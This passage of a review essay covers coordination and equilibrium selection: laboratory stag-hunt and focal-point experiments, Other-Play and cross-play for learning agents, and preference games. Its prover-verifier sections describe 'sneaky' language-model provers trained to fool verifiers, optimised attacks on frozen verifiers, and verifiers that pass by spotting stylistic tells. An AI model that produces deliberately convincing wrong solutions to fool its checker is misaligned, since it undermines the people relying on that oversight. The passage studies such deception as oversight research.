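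Biggar and colleagues therefore conjecture that the real obstacle is computation. They believe that if some rule converged in every game and a computer could always calculate its next step quickly, P would equal PPAD, so finding an equilibrium would be easy. The conjecture is hard to prove because a rule with easy steps might still need exponentially many of them. They proved a weaker version for rules whose measure of progress is also easy to calculate, assuming that PPAD is larger than a related class of problems called CLS.

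The theorem still partly applies when the goal is only an approximate equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues extend it to a range of games without exact ties, but only for rules that stop at every approximate equilibrium, and a real learner might keep improving after reaching one. The theorem doesn't apply to random rules. Players who jump to random strategies until they are close to an equilibrium will eventually find one, although this can take exponential time. Whether the theorem extends to optimistic learning, which uses information from earlier rounds, is an open question.

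Developers who train agents separately face another limit. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2003 that no deterministic learning rule reaches equilibrium in every game if each player adjusts using only its own payoffs and how the others are playing. This holds even among games with only one equilibrium. These limits do not prevent learning from converging in assistance games, where each player's improvement also raises the other's payoff, but they matter more for agents that bargain for different principals and for competing AI providers. A guarantee that covers every equilibrium, such as the one Collina and colleagues prove for providers, does not cover agents that are still cycling when training stops.

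## Laboratory experiments with people in coordination games

One player in an assistance game is a person, and the judge in a verification game may be one too. A developer can choose how the machine learns but not how the person learns, so the equilibria people reach limit what the machine can assume about its partner. Economists have studied these equilibria in laboratory experiments for more than thirty years.

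### How the experiments work

*A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) describes the usual design. Experimenters repeatedly pair people at random and anonymously to play the same small game. They announce the rules and payoffs publicly, show each person the outcome after every round, and pay according to the points earned. They also make frequent repeat pairings unlikely, so that each round tests how people play the game rather than how they treat a familiar partner.

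These experiments give clean results about a well-defined game, but people meet AI systems under different conditions. Someone may use the same assistant for months, and in an assistance game the robot doesn't know the payoffs. The participants are mostly university students, who play for an hour or two and earn perhaps $20 to $40. The experiments are better evidence about how strangers first behave with each other than about habits people form over years.

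### Group size and the worst equilibrium

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, asked each member of a group to choose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each person's payoff in dollars was

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

If everyone chooses the same level, nobody gains by changing alone, so the game has seven equilibria in which no player randomises. Their payoffs range from $0.70 per person at level 1 to $1.30 at level 7. All seven are strict, so the standard refinements don't remove any of them.

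The 107 participants played in groups of 14 to 16. In the first round, 31% chose effort level 7 and only 2% chose level 1. By the tenth round, 72% chose level 1, and the lowest effort in every group was 1. Most fixed pairs playing the same game reached level 7.

The payoffs help explain the difference between pairs and groups of 15. Suppose each of the other players chooses 7 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Choosing 7 instead of 1 gains $0.60 if all the others choose 7 and loses $0.60 otherwise. In a pair, 7 is therefore the better choice when p is above 50%. In a group of 15, all 14 others have to choose 7, so p must be above about 95%.

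Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern to uncertainty about what others will do. Crawford (1997) notes in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that participants were uncertain only about each other's choices, not about the payoffs.

A group's earlier play affects its later choices more when a single doubter has less influence on the outcome. In *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (1991), the same three economists made payoffs depend on the group's median choice instead of its lowest. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, report that the median choice in the first round always determined which equilibrium these groups reached. They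 add that large groups reached the best equilibrium only after coordinating well in another version of the game.

A person with one assistant is closer to a fixed pair than to a group of 15, which is encouraging for assistance games, but a system that works well only if every user cooperates is closer to the large group.

### Stag hunts with the same threshold

In 2001, Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John van Huyck published an experiment in which 192 people each played one of three stag hunts for 75 rounds. In all three, players earned 45 points each for hunting stag together and 0 for hunting it alone, and only the payoffs for hare differed. The table also shows how many more points stag earns than hare, on average, when the partner hunts stag with probability p. The shares come from *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020),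 which pooled this experiment with seven others. The first row includes 64 people from a later experiment with equivalent payoffs.

| Hare, if partner hunts stag | Hare, if partner hunts hare | Advantage of stag | Chose stag, round 1 | Chose stag, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 12 | 15(p − 0.8) | 75% | 71% |
| 40 | 20 | 25(p − 0.8) | 70% | 55% |
| 35 | 40 | 50(p − 0.8) | 53% | 31% |

In all three games, stag is the better choice only if the other player chooses stag with a probability above 0.8. Payoff dominance selects stag and risk dominance selects hare in all three, but behaviour differed a lot between the games.

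One explanation is that people learn to avoid stag faster when a wrong choice reduces their payoff more, as it does in the bottom row. Another is that hare becomes safer further down the table, where it yields 35 or 40 in the last game, compared with 12 or 42 in the first. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* tests the two explanations separately. Increasing the loss from a wrong choice had no effect when relative riskiness was held constant. Changing the relative riskiness while holding that loss constant sharply increased the share of people who hunted hare. This suggests that people respond to how much an option's payoff can vary, which neither selection criterion takes into account.

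### Basin size as a predictor

Dal Bó and colleagues looked for a better predictor in the pooled data from 970 people in 90 sessions. They measured the size of stag's basin of attraction, defined as the highest probability of the partner choosing hare at which stag is still worth choosing. This size is 0.2 for all three games in the table above, and stag is risk-dominant when the size is larger than 0.5.

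Most earlier experiments had used basins between 0.2 and 0.33, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran one with a wider range. Seventy students played 16 stag hunts at once in each of 15 rounds, changing partners between rounds. Hunting stag together always paid 90 and hunting hare together always paid 60. The table gives seven of the games.

| Hare, if partner hunts stag | Stag, if partner hunts hare | Stag's basin | Chose stag, round 1 | Chose stag, round 15 |
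|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10 | 0.09 | 40% | 9% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.20 | 60% | 50% |
| 65 | 20 | 0.38 | 47% | 20% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.53 | 59% | 40% |
| 25 | 10 | 0.57 | 63% | 57% |
| 45 | 30 | 0.60 | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 40 | 0.76 | 84% | 97% |

By the last round, a majority chose the risk-dominant option in 14 of the 16 games, while a majority chose stag in only seven. Risk dominance seems to predict choices well in these games, but it did worse in the pooled data, where people played one game at a time. By round 8 of those experiments, most people chose stag in six of the eleven payoff settings in which hare was risk-dominant.

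Dal Bó and colleagues then recruited 134 more people, each of whom played only one of two games from their set. In the game with a basin of 0.38, the share choosing stag now rose with experience and reached high levels, with the same payoffs as before. To test whether playing 16 games had been too complicated, they gave another group a single game with five options. That group behaved much like the people with two options, so complexity of this kind doesn't explain the difference.

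Basin size is the most reliable of these predictors, since a larger basin went with more stag hunting in both kinds of experiment. But the relationship holds only on average. In the game with a basin of 0.57, one session ended with more than 90% choosing stag and another fell below 20%. Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the criteria's failures. In one version, points determined the chance of winning $35, which should make people indifferent to risk in points, but this made no significant difference to behaviour by the last round in any of the 16 games.

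### A test of global games

Heinemann and colleagues tested the theory of global games with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, who played in groups of 15. Each person chose between a safe payment and a risky option that paid Y points if enough people chose it and nothing otherwise. The computer drew Y at random between 10 and 90, and the number of people needed fell as Y rose. In the most common version, 10 people were needed at Y = 40 and five at Y = 60. In some sessions everyone saw Y, and in others each person saw a private estimate that could be off by up to 10 points.

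Nearly everyone chose the risky option only when Y, or their estimate of it, was above some threshold. The table compares the theoretical thresholds in the most common version with the average level of Y above which the risky option succeeded.

| | Safe payment of 20 | Safe payment of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | 20 | 50 |
| Risk dominance | 44 | 67.4 |
| Global game, with very small private errors | 44 | 64 |
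| Best worst-case payoff | 76 | 76 |
| Observed, everyone saw Y | 40.5 | 52.8 |
| Observed, private estimates | 44.2 | 54.7 |

People's behavior was close to the global-game threshold when the safe payment was 20, but closer to payoff dominance when it was 50. For a safe payment of 50 and the private errors Heinemann and colleagues used in the experiment, global-game theory predicts a threshold of 66, about 11 points above the observed average.

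The theory predicts the direction of changes more accurately. When success required fewer people, thresholds fell, which risk dominance and the global-game solution predict but payoff dominance does not. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), concludes that changes in the payoffs affected behaviour as the global-game solution predicts.

Play was stable with public information, even though several equilibria might suggest instability. People coordinated better when everyone saw Y than when they had private estimates of it, and thresholds were about 2.5 points lower. A single value of Y separated all the failures from all the successes in 24 of the 26 stages with public information, compared with nine of the 24 stages with private estimates. A developer who publishes how a system works may therefore help users coordinate.

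Heinemann and colleagues also counted how often each rule's prediction fell within two points of the observed threshold when everyone saw Y. Payoff dominance was this close in 36% of stages, risk dominance and the global-game solution in 18% each, and maximising the worst-case payoff in none. The simple assumption that each other person takes the risk with probability two thirds gave a prediction this close in 64% of stages.

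They chose two thirds after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on other experiments. It correctly predicts both minimum-effort results. A two-thirds chance that the other person chooses 7 is enough to make 7 the better choice in a pair, but the chance that 14 people all choose 7 would be only about 0.3%. It fails in Dal Bó and colleagues' 16-game experiment. At two thirds, stag should be the better choice whenever its basin of attraction is larger than one third, but in three such games only 19% to 36% of people chose stag by the end.

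### Messages before play

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which players earned 1,000 points for hunting stag together, nothing for hunting it alone, and 800 for hunting hare, whatever the other player did. Without messages, the great majority hunted hare. Players reached the stag equilibrium when both could first announce what they intended to do, but not reliably when only one could.

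After a one-way announcement, the sender can't be sure the other player believed it, and with these payoffs the sender needs to be at least 80% confident. Announcements from both players reassure them both. But Cooper and colleagues also studied games with an additional cooperative option, where one-way messages increased play of the better equilibrium and two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures.

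Charness (2000), in *A Test of Aumann's Conjecture*, used one-way written signals to test Aumann's argument that a promise to hunt stag can be uninformative. When players sent the signal before choosing their action, most pairs coordinated on the better equilibrium. People evidently trust promises more than Aumann's argument allows. This trust helps a machine that keeps its promises but also makes people vulnerable to one that breaks them.

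### Focal points

People can use labels to coordinate without communicating. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) asked some people to name anything they liked in a category, and paid others for giving the same answer as an unknown partner. Asked for a colour, the first group most often chose blue (39%), while the second most often chose red (59%). Asked for a positive number, the most common answer was 7 in the first group (11%) and 1 in the second (40%). Their companion paper, *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games* (1994), tests whether people draw on shared ideas of what stands out when equilibria differ only in their labels.

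The change from blue to red matters for a robot that predicts a person's signals from what that person would do alone, as the literal robot in Lazarski and Fisac's method does, because people who are trying to coordinate may choose something else. A developer who wants to know which convention users expect should therefore observe people who have a reason to match a partner's choice.

Labels work much less well when the players' interests differ even slightly. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) found that salient labels often produced coordination when payoffs were equal, but that people frequently failed to coordinate with "even minutely asymmetric payoffs". In one version, people imagined that they and a student they couldn't talk to were each choosing between two Chicago skyscrapers (instructions in the paper's web appendix).

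The incentives alone can't explain so large an effect. Suppose one player gets 100 if they meet at the famous building and 101 if they meet at the other, and the second player's payoffs are reversed. The first player should still go to the famous building if the probability that the second will be there is above 50.25%, compared with 50% when the payoffs are equal.

Crawford and colleagues suggest that people reason only a few steps ahead. Someone who doesn't think about the partner goes to the building that pays them more, while someone who expects the partner to do that goes to the partner's favourite. Two people of the same type therefore go to different buildings. Players in an assistance game have the same payoffs, so they aren't tempted to favour their own option. Agents that bargain for different principals are, so their developers have less reason to rely on them coordinating on an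 obvious choice.

### Codes made from meaningless symbols

People can also create a convention when no label stands out. In *Experimental evidence on the evolution of the meaning of messages*, Blume, DeJong and colleagues (1998) studied games like the drink example and found that small groups gave meaningless symbols a shared meaning fairly quickly. Crawford warns in the survey that it can be hard to stop participants from bringing a common language into the laboratory.

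Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues extended the design in *David Lewis in the Lab*, running 20 sessions with 12 students each. In each session, six students were senders and six were receivers, and the computer re-paired them every round. In the games with two states, they played two blocks of 60 rounds. In each round, the computer showed each sender one of two symbols, the sender chose one of two signals, and the receiver guessed the symbol. Each student then learned whether their pair had succeeded.

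When both symbols were equally likely, groups quickly developed a code. They were less likely to develop one when one symbol came up more often, or when there were three symbols and three signals. The learning models described earlier predict both difficulties. In the sessions where one symbol came up 90% of the time, a receiver could ignore the signals, always guess that symbol, and be right 90% of the time, so a perfect code could add only ten percentage points. A person checking an AI system's arguments is in a similar position if nearly all of its claims are true, since accepting every claim already works most of the time.

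Senders and receivers in these games always wanted the same thing. In *Evolution of communication with partial common interest*, Blume, DeJong and colleagues instead varied how far the players' interests agreed, using both meaningless symbols and messages with an established meaning. They found that equilibrium selection criteria were "helpful but imperfect predictors" of how often people reached each equilibrium as the incentives changed. A less ambitious prediction, based only on the interests sender and receiver shared, was always consistent with the data.

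## Training experiments with learning agents and language models

Students who invent a code in a laboratory can use it only with people who have learned the same code. Learning agents have the same problem, but it is easier to measure in them because researchers can repeat the training as often as they like.

Researchers usually train agents for cooperative games by self-play, in which one program controls both players and improves them together. To check whether training always leads to the same convention, they use cross-play, which means repeating the training with a different seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) and pairing agents from separate runs. If agents score well with their own partners and badly in cross-play, the runs have probably settled on incompatible equilibria.

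### Good partners for themselves

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested self-play agents with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. They have to work together, and in one of the five kitchens neither cook can serve a soup alone.

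Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained two models, on separate sets of these games, to imitate the players. They used one model as a training partner for some of their agents and the other as a substitute for a person during tests. Agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with copies of themselves but much worse with the substitute, where they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated human play. Agents trained with the human model did much better with the substitute. Tests with real people showed the same pattern in most kitchens, though less strongly.

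The stand-in played imperfectly, which lowers the best score any partner could reach. This doesn't fully explain the self-play agents' low scores, because an agent trained directly with the stand-in scored far higher with it than they did. The stand-in may have followed a different convention, or it may have made mistakes that the self-play agents had never had to deal with. The experiment doesn't separate these two reasons for the remaining gap.

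Mistakes like these are harmless in zero-sum games. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a machine that expects to win 3 points gets 7 when the person plays badly. In their common-payoff example, the machine aims for an outcome worth 8 to both players, but a mistake by the person leaves each of them with 1. Success at chess or Go is therefore poor evidence that self-play produces good assistants.

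### Other-Play

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) traced many cross-play failures to symmetries, which are ways of relabelling a game without changing anything else. Self-play agents learn together, so they can break a symmetry in any way, and agents from another run may break it differently.

In their example, two players each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine. Two agents from separate runs match one time in nine, so their average reward is about 0.11. They would do much better by both pulling the tenth lever, which they can identify without a label because its reward is different.

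Other-Play finds the tenth lever by changing the training objective. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected reward when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. Other-Play instead maximises

average over φ in Φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where Φ is the set of the game's symmetries and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. In practice, each agent sees the game under its own random relabelling in every episode, so the two can't agree on an arbitrary choice. In the simulation, Other-Play agents scored 0.9 both in training and in cross-play. Self-play agents scored 1 in training and failed to coordinate in cross-play.

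Hu and colleagues prove that when both designers use Other-Play, neither can do better by switching to another learning rule, and that no other equilibrium between designers has a higher payoff. The proof assumes that the designers share no labels for actions or states. The result also doesn't guarantee a good payoff with a partner that was trained differently. For example, an Other-Play agent that pulls the tenth lever gets nothing when paired with a self-play agent that pulls a different one.

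The method also works only if the game has some asymmetry. In the drink game with unlabelled buttons, a robot trained this way can only guess and can't score above 0.5, for the same reason that no rule ignoring labels can select a convention.

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, is a harder test. Each player sees the other's cards but not their own, and the pair scores up to 25 points by playing the cards in each of five colours in ascending order. Players can give a limited number of hints, each telling the other player which of their cards have a certain colour or rank. Good players agree on extra meanings for these hints. According to Carroll and colleagues, some earlier agents had learned to use "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no person would immediately understand.

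The five colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 120 ways. Other-Play prevents agents from giving a particular colour a private meaning. Hu and colleagues report that their agents scored higher than self-play agents in cross-play and, in preliminary tests, when paired with people.

Other-Play requires the designer to know the symmetries in advance. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) removes this requirement by learning relabellings that preserve the expected score of the best self-play policies. Agents trained with only 11 learned relabellings coordinated well in cross-play. Applying relabellings to already trained agents also improved coordination in every population tested, so a developer may be able to fix poor coordination without retraining the agent.

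### Telling the agent which convention to use

A person could also say which convention they expect. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, used written instructions to steer training towards one equilibrium. A language model reads the instruction and a short description of the situation, and rates each possible action. The learning agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

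Q + λ log p,

where Q is the reward the agent expects, p is the probability the language model gives the action, and λ sets how much the instruction counts. The language model's ratings serve the same purpose as the reference policy in a preference game. When several policies earn the same reward, they favour the one closest to the instruction.

Hu and Sadigh first tried this in a small game. Alice sees which of five balls are worth +1 and which −1, and says a number to Bob, who can't see the values. Bob picks up a ball or quits, and any ball he has picked up is worth −1 from then on. Many codes are optimal, and ordinary training produced different ones with different seeds. Most such codes would baffle a person. With the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner", all ten runs reached the natural code, in which Bob takes the ball Alice names and quits when she repeats a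 number. The instruction didn't cover quitting, so the agents had to learn that part from the rewards.

In Hanabi, they trained one agent to treat colour hints as a signal to play a card and another to treat rank hints that way. Experienced players use both conventions. Ten people each played one game with an ordinary agent, one with one of these instructed agents without seeing its instruction, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction. A pair that makes three bad plays loses and scores 0, and the last column of the table leaves out those games.

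| Agent | Score with itself | Score with other seeds | Score with people | Games lost | Average of finished games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.96 | 23.77 | 9.80 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| Instructed, person not told | 23.78 or 23.92 | 23.77 or 23.78 | 7.80 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Instructed, person told | 23.78 or 23.92 | 23.77 or 23.78 | 18.70 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

Training the agent on a convention that people already use made no clear difference by itself. People did much better only when they knew which convention it was. Pairs that finished a game scored about the same in all three conditions (last column), which suggests that knowing the instruction mainly helped people avoid losing outright. The sample is small, but the difference between one lost game and six is large.

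The table also shows that good cross-play between seeds doesn't guarantee good play with people. The ordinary agents scored almost as well with agents from other seeds as with their own partners, yet half of their games with people ended in failure. Hu and Sadigh had started every run from the same trained policy instead of from scratch, which probably explains much of the agreement between seeds. Two companies probably wouldn't share a starting policy. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) addresses this weakness by testing how robust coordination methods are to differences in implementation, which is closer to the situation of developers who write their own training code.

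### Preparing for several conventions

If a developer can't tell users which convention to follow, the agent has to cope with whatever they do. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) generated a range of conventions by searching for policies that work badly with one another, and trained an agent to play with all of them. In a test with 25 people in one Overcooked kitchen, this agent was the only one of four to beat 3.25, the average score of people paired with an expert human. The result was only just significant (p = 0.045), which is weak evidence when comparing four agents.

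When the conventions required different moves, the self-play convention fit the people's behaviour only about half the time, and no single convention would have been right for everyone.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the Overcooked kitchens as well as the partners during training. In its test, 73 people played with agents from six methods, including the 2023 one, in random order, and the new method's agents coordinated best. Varied training has therefore continued to work, although Overcooked gives people only a few conventions to choose from.

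*AssistanceZero* (2025) applies assistance games to the video game Minecraft, where an assistant tries to help a person build a structure without seeing the plan. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures, whereas most earlier work considered a small number of goals. The assistant learned by helping a model that imitates human builders. On structures that hadn't appeared in training, the pair completed about 80% of the goal, with 27% coming from the assistant. The assistant did better than one trained with a carefully tuned version of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

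This shows that a program can find a good assistant policy in a game far too large for the exact planners described earlier. But the human model stays fixed while the assistant learns, so the assistant is solving a single-player problem, and the data used to build the human model determine the convention. That is a reasonable way to select an equilibrium if future users behave like the people in the data. The experiment doesn't show what happens when users adapt to the assistant.

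### Prover-verifier games in small simulations

In a prover-verifier game, a developer wants to know whether training has produced a verifier that no prover can fool. Accuracy during training doesn't show this because, as Anil and colleagues point out, a verifier can score well without checking any proof, by noticing a "tell" such as a quirk in the messages a prover sends when its claim is false. They therefore froze each trained verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by optimising the messages directly.

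Small networks were trained on the binary erasure game with 16 possible messages, and the verifier was updated five times for each update of the prover. After about 400 steps, the verifier accepted only the message that proves the answer is yes, and it made no errors under either attack. A second verifier, trained for comparison with a prover whose objective was always for the verifier to be right, accepted every false claim under attack.

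A second task used images of 10 by 10 squares containing a small plus sign. The verifier had to determine the colour of the plus but could see only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look. When the claim was true, the prover sent the location of the plus. When it was false, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected the claim. This verifier also held up under attack, scoring 0.99 against optimised messages, while the one trained with a cooperative prover again accepted every false claim and scored zero. Anil and colleagues label these scores as precision in their tables but as specificity, the share of false claims rejected, in the captions. Specificity fits the numbers, because a verifier that recognises every true claim can't have a precision of zero.

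In these simulations, training reached the equilibrium the theory recommends, as far as the attacks could show, even though the players learned simultaneously and this version of the game also has a babbling equilibrium. The comparison shows how much the prover's incentives matter, since a prover that is always honest in training gives the verifier no reason to learn to check anything.

### Prover-verifier games with language models

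Kirchner and colleagues scaled the method up to models from the GPT-4 family, using primary-school mathematics problems. In each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier provers, then trained a new prover against that verifier. They asked the prover to be helpful half the time and sneaky the other half.

The baseline was a model trained only to get the right answer. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and people given 45 seconds to check each one made more mistakes. When the model was trained with the game, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. But the model trained with the game solved only about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the baseline, according to Kim and Lee's summary.

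The theorem describes a verifier that no prover can fool, and these verifiers became harder to fool. After the initial round, 8,000 training steps were not enough for any of three kinds of attack to break a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Two of the attacks kept breaking a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's power until round 4. Even smaller verifiers made training unstable, and verifiers as large as the prover did not become more robust.

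But this is evidence only that the players moved towards the equilibrium. In the main run, Kirchner and colleagues ended each round when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions had become as convincing as the helpful prover's right ones. The verifier would then gain by changing its strategy, so the players were not in equilibrium. The researchers aimed only for an approximate local equilibrium, in which small changes to a player's strategy bring that player little or no gain.

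The choice of reward also raises doubts about how closely the theory applies. The theorem requires a solution that fits the prover's role to always earn more than one that doesn't. The reward that worked best breaks this rule because it gives every solution with a below-average score the same penalty of 1. A helpful prover therefore loses 1 for a correct solution that the verifier scores slightly below average, but only 0.1 for a wrong solution that scores 0.1 above average.

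A reward that does follow the rule worked less well. The sneaky prover didn't consistently need more steps to succeed in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier separate them without checking the mathematics. If so, this is the kind of tell that Anil and colleagues warned about. A sneaky prover could gain by copying the helpful style, so this isn't a bad equilibrium, but training can still get stuck there if the prover doesn't discover that style. Kirchner and colleagues add that better tuning or more rounds might have solved the problem.

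Hammond and Adam-Day compared several protocols on the harder task of deciding whether a Python program meets its specification. They had a model insert subtle bugs into programs written by people, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. They trained both with eight rounds of expert iteration, which means fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts. Every protocol did better than a verifier trained alone. The largest gains, about 11%, came from their own protocol, in which the verifier can question the prover over several rounds, and from a version with two provers.

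Some verifiers drifted towards rejecting everything because of how expert iteration selects training data, although the result looks rather like a babbling equilibrium. Suppose half the programs are correct, and the verifier accepts half of the correct ones and a tenth of the faulty ones. Expert iteration keeps only the verifier's right decisions, and 64% of those are rejections, so the next verifier learns that rejection is usually right.

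Hammond and Adam-Day corrected this by replacing some of the verifier's decisions with the true answers during training. This change made every protocol more reliable on the programs it had found hardest, although average accuracy rose for some protocols and fell for others. The verifier trained alone also improved greatly. The 11% gain was therefore measured against a baseline that the original training method had weakened, and the proofs themselves may add less.

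Kim and Lee tested their decoupled game on similar mathematics problems. In this game, a translator rewrites the solutions of a solver that has already been trained. The table gives the share of test problems each system answered correctly.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
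| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system lost almost no accuracy. This confirms that the translator is faithful, one of the properties the theorem guarantees at equilibrium. The evidence that the verifier is complete and sound is much weaker. Kim and Lee report two rounds of training, and the sneaky translator needed more steps to succeed in the second. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

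They also suggest that the ordinary game did poorly because its prover had to write the proof without reasoning first. The models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, and current models usually reason before they answer, so the loss of accuracy could be quite different today.

### Preference games

The colour example of Ana, Bob and Carla comes from an experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues. They generated 2,048 comparisons from the three people's rankings and trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. When trained with a method based on the preference game, the model named each colour about 33% of the time, as the theory predicts. After standard training with a reward model, it named green every time. Since the three colours are tied, Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard the choice of green as arbitrary.

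Both methods also behaved as the theory predicts in the earlier example of five people. The preference game led to blue almost every time, and standard training led to red. With green removed from the options, standard training switched to blue, although nobody had changed their preference between red and blue.

These results show that training can find a maximal lottery in a game with three options. They don't test equilibrium selection, because each of these games has only one maximal lottery. Each pair of colours appeared in about 683 comparisons, so random sampling alone would still typically move a colour's share in the exact solution by about three percentage points.

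Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, trained Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, on ordinary requests. The model being trained competes against several earlier versions of itself instead of one opponent. After three rounds, it won 52.3% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, compared with 48.0% for the best earlier Nash method and 45.0% for the model before this training. On AlpacaEval 2, another set of prompts, the corresponding figures were 57.3%, 56.1% and 50.2%. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged the answers.

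These scores show better answers, which a developer wants, but they don't show that the policy is close to an equilibrium. Showing that would require a measure such as the duality gap, which Wu and colleagues define but don't include in their main results. The preferences in the main experiment also came from a single reward model, which gives each answer one score and so can't produce a cycle like Ana, Bob and Carla's. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the cases where preference games differ most from reward maximisation.

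Wu and colleagues also trained three policies together, each with its own reward model. In this setup, the game is not guaranteed to converge. The three policies scored between 56.0% and 59.6% on AlpacaEval 2, and a different one did best on a third benchmark. A developer using this method would still have to choose which of the three to release.

Neither study's main results compare policies trained from different seeds or different reference models. This gap matters because the theorems predict that the starting model largely determines the answers to near-tied questions. Testing this would require two starting models, one set of preferences and a collection of near-tied questions. The Hanabi runs come closest, since separate seeds agree when they share a starting policy, but Hanabi is a different kind of game.

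### Language models as players

Language models can also settle on conventions without further training, by responding to earlier rounds of a game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied groups of at least 24 agents, all copies of one model. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a shared list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they didn't. The groups came to agree on one name, even though each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and didn't know that it belonged to a larger group.

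All the names had the same payoff, so under a theory that ignores labels, each should win equally often. Some names won far more often than others, even when a single agent with no history showed no preference between them. The bias must therefore have come from how agents responded to their experience. For example, agents might be slower to abandon one name than another after a failed match, which would give that name a larger basin of attraction in the learning dynamics. A developer who tests one copy of a model at a time would miss this kind of bias.

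Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a different name. If these agents made up a large enough minority, they could switch the whole group to that name, and the size needed varied between models. Whoever controls a few agents in a population may therefore be able to choose its convention.

Akata and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, had models play two-player games for ten rounds. GPT-4 did badly in a game where both players want to match but each prefers a different option. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option even when paired with a simple program that took turns, so the two matched only about half the time. It did better when the prompt asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing. This prompt also improved its coordination with human partners in a test with 195 people.

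GPT-4 could predict the other player's pattern but didn't use the prediction until asked to, so its behaviour looks more like a failure of reasoning than a preference for one equilibrium. Current models reason at length before acting and may well have overcome this failure. A population's tendency to favour one convention is less obviously a mistake, since every convention in that game was equally good. There is no particular reason to expect more capable models to lose this tendency. But both studies used models released in 2024 or earlier, and the favoured conventions could change with every new model.

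None of these experiments follows a deployed system. A company whose assistant has long-term users could search its records for conventions, for instance by checking whether the same short request has come to mean different things for different people. Replacing the model would be a natural cross-play test. If experienced users had more trouble with the new model than newcomers did, they had probably learned a convention that the new model doesn't share.
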